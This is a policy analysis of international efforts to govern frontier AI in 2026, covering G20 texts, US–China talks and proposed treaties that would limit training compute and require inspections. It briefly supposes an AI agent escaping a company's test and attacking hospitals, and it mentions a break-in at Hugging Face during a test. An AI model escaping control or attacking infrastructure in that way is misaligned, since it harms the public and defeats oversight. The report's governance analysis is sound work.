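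The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails. In brief:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

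The announcement leaves the most important details open. "Step in" could mean that an engineer can switch off a misbehaving agent or that a government can stop a training run. Independent experts might have a legal right to inspect a company or might need the company's invitation. Burnham called for "urgent international agreement", but did not say whether it would be binding.

The two G20 texts have different aims and status:

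| | Chapel Hill statement | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Adopted by consensus | British proposal |
| Main worry | Rules that hold back innovation | Loss of human control |
| Who governs AI | Each country, with voluntary cooperation | Each country or an international body, still undecided |
| New rules | Only where existing ones fall short | Transparency, incident reporting and independent checks |
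| Cost of waiting | Lost benefits from slower adoption | AI that improves itself before anyone can control it |

### What Chapel Hill means for Manchester

The Chapel Hill consensus isn't binding, so it does not legally prevent the G20 from agreeing to something stronger. Ministers also adopted it before the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The US government's changing attitude to the UN panel shows that a state can let a text pass and later oppose the results.

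But the consensus gives any reluctant member a good argument. If Britain proposed an international inspectorate, the United States could reply that every minister in Chapel Hill had agreed to keep governance national. The Compact would fit the September text much better if each country carried out the checks itself. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute could test models in Britain, and its American counterpart could do the same in the United States.

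Technical standards offer another way around the problem. The Carolina Principles support international standards that specify the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. Burnham's office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami in December. Washington might be more willing to accept a common standard for testing whether people can shut down an agent than to accept a common regulator.

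Any G20 member can block consensus, so a text can be only as strong as the most reluctant member will accept. Suppose each of 21 members had a 5% chance of blocking a mild text, independently of the others. The text would pass with probability 0.95^21, or 34%. If a stronger text raised each member's chance of blocking to 10%, the probability would fall to 11%. Real governments bargain and influence each other, so the true odds could be better. Lutnick complained that some like to "stay out of consensus to make a point", but standing alone is also embarrassing, and a host can use that embarrassment to press holdouts to agree.

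Britain could try to go ahead without the most reluctant members, as G20 leaders did when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 despite a US boycott of the summit. But a Compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most authority over frontier developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

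### Why Britain is waiting to legislate

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for a dedicated AI bill. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham accepted that this bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

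There are practical reasons for this order. Most frontier developers are outside Britain and could delay releasing models in Britain if they disliked its rules. An international standard would also spare companies a different test in every country. And a government that wants to be a neutral mediator may prefer not to enter negotiations with its own law as the model.

The order has serious drawbacks, though, because it gives other governments, especially the United States, an indirect veto over whether Britain protects its own public. Britain is also better placed than most countries to legislate, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The EU passed the AI Act without waiting for a global agreement. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for comprehensive legislation, with duties that depend on the risk a system poses. The government replied ten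 days before Burnham's announcement and emphasised the role of existing regulators.

Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. If METR's trend continues, by then models will complete tasks about ten times as long as they could a year earlier. Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the summit. They could do so only through national law or voluntary arrangements with the companies.

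### How far the texts go

Here "general" means that the governments mentioned risks without identifying severe ones, and a dash means that they took no clear position.

| Text | Who agreed | 1. Serious risks | 2. Binding rules | 3. Ability to slow or halt | 4. Slow, halt or prohibit now | 5. Treaty limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Yes | – | – | – | – |
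| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Seoul companies, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Yes | – | – | Only above the companies' own thresholds | – |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | General | – | – | – | – |
| UN Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | General Assembly, by consensus | Asks a panel to assess them | – | – | – | – |
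| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | General | – | – | – | – |
| Chapel Hill, September 2026 | G20 ministers, by consensus | General | Only to fill gaps | – | – | Prefers national policy |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Yes | Yes, for testing | Implied | – | Asks states to explore an institution |
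| Paris, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | – | Undecided |

No government text discussed here goes as far as the fourth proposition. The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted testing before release, but even they did not ask companies to train less.

The Call for Control comes closest to the fifth, because its signatories want states to explore an institution that could carry out much of the work a treaty on limits would require. But the institution would mainly inspect American and Chinese companies, and neither country's government had signed the Call.

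## Where the United States and China stand

A limit on scaling needs the American and Chinese governments, because almost everyone it would restrain works under one of them. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The hardware is just as concentrated. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found 75% of the computing power in their sample in the United States and 15% in China. (The sample covered only 10–20% of the world's total.)

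The United States and its allies also control most of the supply of advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Aidan Powers-Riggs argues that President Trump can't downgrade support for Taiwan without endangering America's AI ambitions. If Washington and Beijing both wanted a limit, each could impose it on its own companies, and the chip-making countries could refuse to supply developers elsewhere who ignored it.

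One government acting alone would achieve much less. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If the gap is still about that size and Chinese developers keep up their pace, the United States would lose its lead about seven months into a one-year halt. Their pace might slow, however, because some of their progress comes from learning from American models. The estimate also suggests that the United States could slow down for a few months without falling behind.

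### The American position

In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on reporting large training runs. Three days later he signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That July, the White House published an AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, which told federal agencies to remove rules that hinder AI, speed up permits for data centres and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The White House also wanted officials to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling them. The administration accepted that frontier AI was risky, but worried more about losing the race for AI dominance.

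The administration took the same attitude to the United Nations. In September 2025, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI there, but that same week Trump told the General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to help verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons.

Trump's tone changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). When he hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails",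 as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. (The remark is in Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.)

On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", short for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, has "globalist" instead of "robust". That would be a narrower objection, because it would leave room for American laws, but in both versions he also rejected attempts to control AI more generally.

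These statements conflict less than they seem to. Trump moved from mocking the danger to acknowledging some of it, which brought him closer to the first proposition, that frontier AI poses serious risks. But he never accepted a measure that might make the United States lose its lead. By that standard, he would reject a guardrail that slowed American companies unless it slowed Chinese ones at least as much, and he has shown no interest in the kind of treaty that could ensure this.

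On 4 October, between the second and third summits, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the president sees AI largely as a security problem. A task force can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but it can't by itself create a legal power to stop a training run.

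### Dissent in Congress

Many members of Congress want more regulation than the president does. Two senior Republicans are among the senators negotiating the bill that would let the government block unsafe models. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill that would put the most advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before release and fine developers who refused at least $1 million a day. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would limit scaling far more directly than testing would. None of these proposals has become law.

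Other members disagree with Trump because they want to be tougher on China. In October 2025 the Senate voted to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress dropped the requirement from the final defence bill. Someone may favour both strict chip controls and strict rules for American developers, as Hawley does, and still distrust any treaty with Beijing. Opposition to the president's AI policy is therefore weak evidence of support for an international limit.

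### The Chinese position

The Chinese government has called for global rules much more consistently than the American government, but it has not called for rules that would limit scaling. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He wanted AI to stay under human control, testing based on a system's risk, and a greater voice for developing countries. He also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, a day after the United States tightened its export controls on chips.

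In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at an annual conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published its own plan. The Chinese plan covers data, energy use, computing infrastructure, technical standards, risk testing and sharing information about threats. It also supports the UN's scientific panel and its global dialogue. Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate AI development and governance. At the conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

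Xi's main demands in 2026 were that AI remain under human control and that countries build a governance framework with broad consensus. The phrase about a framework with broad consensus goes back at least to a Politburo meeting in April 2025, and it describes how much support the framework should have but not its contents. Two days after Xi's trip to Washington in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should play the central role and that China would keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026, in Japanese).

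"Human control" is as ambiguous as "step in" was in Burnham's proposal. Chinese law already requires companies to control the content their models generate for the public. An official could describe this as human control, though a model could comply even if nobody could switch it off.

China has not publicly offered to cap its training runs, publish their size or let foreign inspectors into its data centres. It also didn't sign the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks or the Call for Control. At home, the government wants AI to spread quickly, and its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. IANS reports that Xi called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" at the Shenzhen meeting. China supports the first proposition and, in its own way, the second, but hasn't endorsed slowing development now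 or a treaty that limits it.

China's reaction to a limit on computing power might depend heavily on how the limit is set. Suppose American developers use five units of computing power for every one that Chinese developers use. A freeze would preserve that ratio, but a common ceiling at China's current level would remove the gap. Washington would probably find the freeze easier to accept, and Beijing the ceiling. Each side could therefore say it favours a limit while rejecting the other's version.

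### Three summits, two sets of accounts

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the two governments described the results somewhat differently:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Fact sheet presented as deals for workers, farmers and industry | "Constructive exchanges" on AI; agreement to launch a dialogue between governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to continue by November; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", to continue in November; a channel for "AI incidents" |
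| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions; "minimum guardrails", undefined | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

The Chinese description of the Beijing summit comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The American description is the title of the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), the leaders discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing on them.

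In DigiChina's forum, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributes part of the momentum behind the Beijing talks to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Chinese officials first suspected that claims about its hacking ability were hype or a pretext for denying them access. They then worried that American companies would build powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing an incentive to agree on practices for misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also expects Beijing to keep pushing AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead.

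Officials from the two countries held AI talks shortly before the Washington summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks as the first of their kind under Trump. Biden's officials had held AI talks with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round.

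At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except on the name of the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI throughout. The dialogue covers AI in general, despite its American name.

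### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headline makes this sound more like a deal than the quotations do, since the two leaders did not define the guardrails. These could involve sharing test results, or only answering each other's calls. Trump made his speech against robust regulation the same day, so he presumably did not mean strict rules for American companies.

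Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on human control but does not quote Trump on AI. It also does not mention an agreement on military AI. On his return, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, counted that agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

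Bessent described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may start without a human. The second is much weaker, since it would let an AI system choose every target once an officer had approved the operation. Either version goes beyond what Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither affects how companies train models.

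### The dialogue and the incident channel

The September statements left most of the work for later. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and planned to take up specific issues in November. It suggests that the two sides first define major risks and the behaviour that counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a say. These topics are sensible, but the commentary is not an official agenda.

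Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

It is unclear whether the November session took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described the next session as set for November. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the Reuters report on Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions one. Either government could count the presidents' conversation as the "exchange" they had promised, but that would be a poor substitute for a meeting of officials who know how to test models. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, thinks the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

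The incident channel is meant for emergencies. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test in one country and attacked hospitals in the other, the government under attack might mistake the attack for a deliberate one and retaliate. A warning could prevent that, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

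A warning also has to be believable. Suppose the victim's government first thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was an accident. It expects a call claiming an accident every time there is one, but also after half of all deliberate attacks. After such a call, the chance of an accident rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. Technical records that are hard to fake would do much more to calm the situation, so it matters a great deal that the rules on sharing information are unsettled.

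### Chips

Chip export controls are the main point of friction. The United States has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies, and Bessent says the H200 remains the best chip they can buy under licence. It performs about as many operations a second as the H100 but has more memory. A Chinese company with 100,000 H200s could train a model using 10^26 operations in about a month.

Few of the chips seem to be reaching China, and this time the obstacle has been largely on the Chinese side. Lee explains that Chinese AI companies want the chips, but security officials fear becoming more dependent on American technology. In November, Bessent cited a "paucity of orders" and thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry.

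Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the chips. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes them as limiting several countries' ability to offer this remote access. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

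Chip controls both help and hurt the prospects for a limit. They give Washington something to trade and slow Chinese training runs. But Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push companies towards self-sufficiency. If the commentators are right, the controls will eventually weaken the supply chain as a possible means of enforcing a limit. The controls also make it easy for Beijing to see any American proposal to restrict computing power as another attempt to hold China back.

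Each government also sees the other's AI as a threat and its own as protection. Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Lee describes very similar fears on the Chinese side. Shared fear can motivate an agreement, but it can also lead each side to build faster.

### First steps or only talk

Supporters of the talks mostly value the channels for contact more than what is discussed. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders. Fudan CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at a Shanghai university, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Former American officials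 take a more pragmatic view in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), arguing that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

That last argument holds even if nobody agrees to a limit. It's a good reason for the United States to attend, but if Chinese officials take the same view, both sides may attend mainly to learn about their rival.

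Sceptics can point to how little has changed. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition continued as before and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts. The two later summits fit this description fairly well. They produced a channel, a dialogue and some shared language about human control, while both countries kept scaling AI and the United States tightened its chip controls.

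The history of the Cold War "red telephone" can support both readings of the incident channel. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and, less than two months later, signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear tests. But they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and both built many more in the meantime.

The sceptics' view of the summits so far is more accurate, since nothing in the published results would change the size of any training run. The optimists could still be right about where the talks lead. A shared definition of a reportable incident would be an easy way to find out, because neither country would have to give up computing power or accept inspectors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

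## Binding agreements: what exists and what has been proposed

No treaty limits the training of frontier models. The first binding international treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention, concerns human rights and largely leaves out models that are still in development. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. Older treaties restrict some uses of AI, but they don't limit how powerful a model may be. For example, a government that used a model to develop a biological weapon would break the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers have proposed much stronger agreements, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts to establish one as still in "very early stages".

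### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention requires each party to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must require transparency and oversight suited to the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content, and must ensure that someone is accountable for harm. For example, if a welfare office used AI to decide who gets benefits, a person it wrongly refused would need a way to find out and seek a remedy.

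These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine prefers "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, so the convention adds little to what frontier developers in Europe must already do.

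The convention's exemptions exclude most of what matters for scaling. A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would apply to how OpenAI ran the test and wouldn't limit the size of the model.

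By September 2026 the convention had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Uruguay, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). China has not signed. The EU became the first party when it ratified the convention in May 2026. This covers all EU member countries but counts as a single ratification.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the Council of Europe. The Dutch government register Overheid.nl lists only the EU's ratification in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and its change log, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, still showed no other at the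 start of September. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. Any ratifications since the start of September could not bring the convention into force before January 2027.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty of 15 articles. Article I forbids states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

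Article IV sets the limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance approval, using only methods on an approved list |
| New model, above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The prohibition would have covered DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times the permitted amount of computation to train. For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to show officials all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. A French university training a model with 10^23 operations would therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing, unless its work fell under an exception, such as one for medical technology.

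The separate limit of 10^23 applies to models that exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations. Many had published weights, which no treaty could recall, but a treaty could still stop people from substantially improving the models. This limit looks more important now than when it was drafted, because reinforcement learning after pretraining seems to account for much of the recent progress.

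#### Chips and research

Articles V to VII would enforce the limits by regulating hardware. Within 120 days, members would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Companies would keep their chips and could keep running existing models. Under the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so smaller clusters could stay outside the system with little danger.

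Officials would also track new chips from the factory. Normally, only treaty members could buy them. If inspectors could not reliably tell what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Article VIII would restrict research, a step the drafters admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include it because a cap on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve, sometimes suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The restrictions would cover research into better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

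These categories would be hard to separate, because a better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one. Article IX proposes to enforce the distinction with interviews, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group with a new idea might not need many chips.

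#### Who decides, and who can leave

Article III creates a technical body to make daily decisions and an Executive Council above it, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it. This process is much faster than amending an ordinary treaty, which matters because efficiency gains can make a threshold obsolete within a year or two.

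Under Article X, a member that suspects cheating can ask for a surprise inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, which leaves a serious gap because China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft relies on whistleblowers and the two countries' intelligence services to discover what inspectors miss, and it would entitle the whistleblowers to asylum.

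Article XII is the most dangerous part of the draft. It lets members act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined. They would normally start with sanctions, but could go as far as sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The drafters think stating this openly would deter violations and reduce misuse. But the council would review a strike only after it had happened, and governments outside the treaty would not have promised not to retaliate.

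A member could withdraw from the treaty under Article XV with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to Article XII afterwards. A country that withdrew therefore could not go back to training frontier models.

### Milder designs

Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to their treaty. It begins with declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, before either country accepts a limit. The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

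Other proposals would let frontier training continue under conditions. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries whose rules met shared safety standards. Member countries would restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries that failed certification. Each government would still regulate its own companies, which would make the scheme easier to accept than one that gave foreign inspectors a veto.

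Licensing is stricter because developers need permission before they train or release a model. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's proposal to combine national rules based on compute with an international AI agency and an agreement on secure chips. Another proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", would build the licence into the hardware and cap the number of operations.

Rebecca Scholefield and two colleagues proposed a conditional treaty in 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The proposal would suit someone who accepts the fifth proposition, that states should bind themselves to limits by treaty, but rejects the fourth because they see no need to slow down yet.

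The choice between a conditional treaty and an immediate limit depends on whether people would recognise the trigger in time. Scher and colleagues doubt they would, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. They add that once such a model exists, banning training is not enough, because governments must also control how people run it. Governments would also have to set up inspections for a conditional treaty well before they needed them. But a conditional treaty would avoid years of unnecessary restrictions if the danger turned out to be distant or small.

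In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a shared laboratory that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments never created it, but Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban they propose. Finke warns that such a project might need unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one of its members.

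| Design | Frontier training at the start | What would stop a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards | Allowed under national rules | Its own government, under pressure from trading partners |
| Licensing | Allowed with permission | Refusal or loss of the licence |
| Conditional treaty | Allowed with audits | A finding that the risks are unacceptable |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Prohibited | The treaty itself |
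| Joint laboratory | Allowed only in the laboratory | A ban on everyone else |

### How a limit would end

A treaty that limits AI needs a clear purpose, or its members won't know when they can relax it. Suppose one government signs because it fears losing control of AI, and another because it fears mass unemployment. If researchers found a way to keep AI under control, the first government would think the treaty had served its purpose, but the second would not.

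Finke studied this problem for a treaty among the NATO countries and China that would cap training compute. Raising the cap in steps would relax such a treaty without ending it. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed contains a test of success that would end the treaty. They mostly deal with members who want to leave early.

A good test would track the real danger, be easy to check, leave governments enough freedom and have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to check but would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Progress in safety research is much more relevant but much harder to judge. In a case Finke describes, testers attacked a system for a total of 3,000 hours, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

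A period without accidents would be weak evidence too, because it would cover only the models the treaty allowed. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends a treaty that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider started catching up.

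The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and they think a halt might have to last for decades. It differs from Finke's plan mainly in what happens if governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume scaling could refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to expire, while the draft would let a council member that wanted to keep the limits veto any change. Governments that worry most about AI should prefer the draft, but others might sign only if they knew the limits would expire.

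### How inspectors would check compliance

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could compare companies' declarations with sales records and watch the few factories that make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues think officials could register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 within ten days and clusters of 100 within a hundred days. Reaching clusters of 16 would take until the second year.

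Smuggling makes it harder to count chips accurately. The drafters estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even if inspectors found 99% of the lower figure, the remaining 1,000 chips could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days, enough for a prohibited run.

Next, inspectors would visit the data centres. The largest ones are hard to hide because satellites can see their power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit other buildings that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they weren't full of chips. But inspectors can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often this measure would lead to false alarms.

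Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long. Software trained on this kind of data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise it.

Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 computing jobs are prohibited training runs, and the software classifies 95% of both permitted and prohibited jobs correctly. It would catch 95 of the prohibited runs and wrongly flag 4,995 permitted jobs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Inspectors could use the software to decide where to look first, but not to prove a violation.

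Metering on the chip would measure computation more directly. In one design, thousands of tiny security circuits hold an allowance of operations that falls as the chip works, and the owner needs a new licence when it runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Existing chips already have counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

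A proof of training would let a developer show what a particular training run did. The developer would keep the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors could repeat the training for a random sample of intervals and check that each produced the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60). Cryptographic versions are meant to do this without revealing the model or the data. However, even a perfect proof of one run would not reveal another run on hidden chips, so inspectors would still need to count the chips.

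Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 hardware methods and rates how ready they are. The methods that a treaty most needs are also the least mature:

| Method | Readiness according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Usable now | Don't cover chips that developers own and run themselves |
| Software that recognises training | Usable now with cooperation; near-term against evasion | Untested against deliberate deception |
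| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Can't identify the work by itself |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Needs coordination between companies |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Among the least mature | Not ready for treaty use |
| Enforcement built into chips | Among the least mature | Not ready for treaty use |

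"Near-term" means a method needs engineering but no fundamental research. According to an estimate Ansari cites, on-chip metering would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If companies started now, it would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries might be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the meters.

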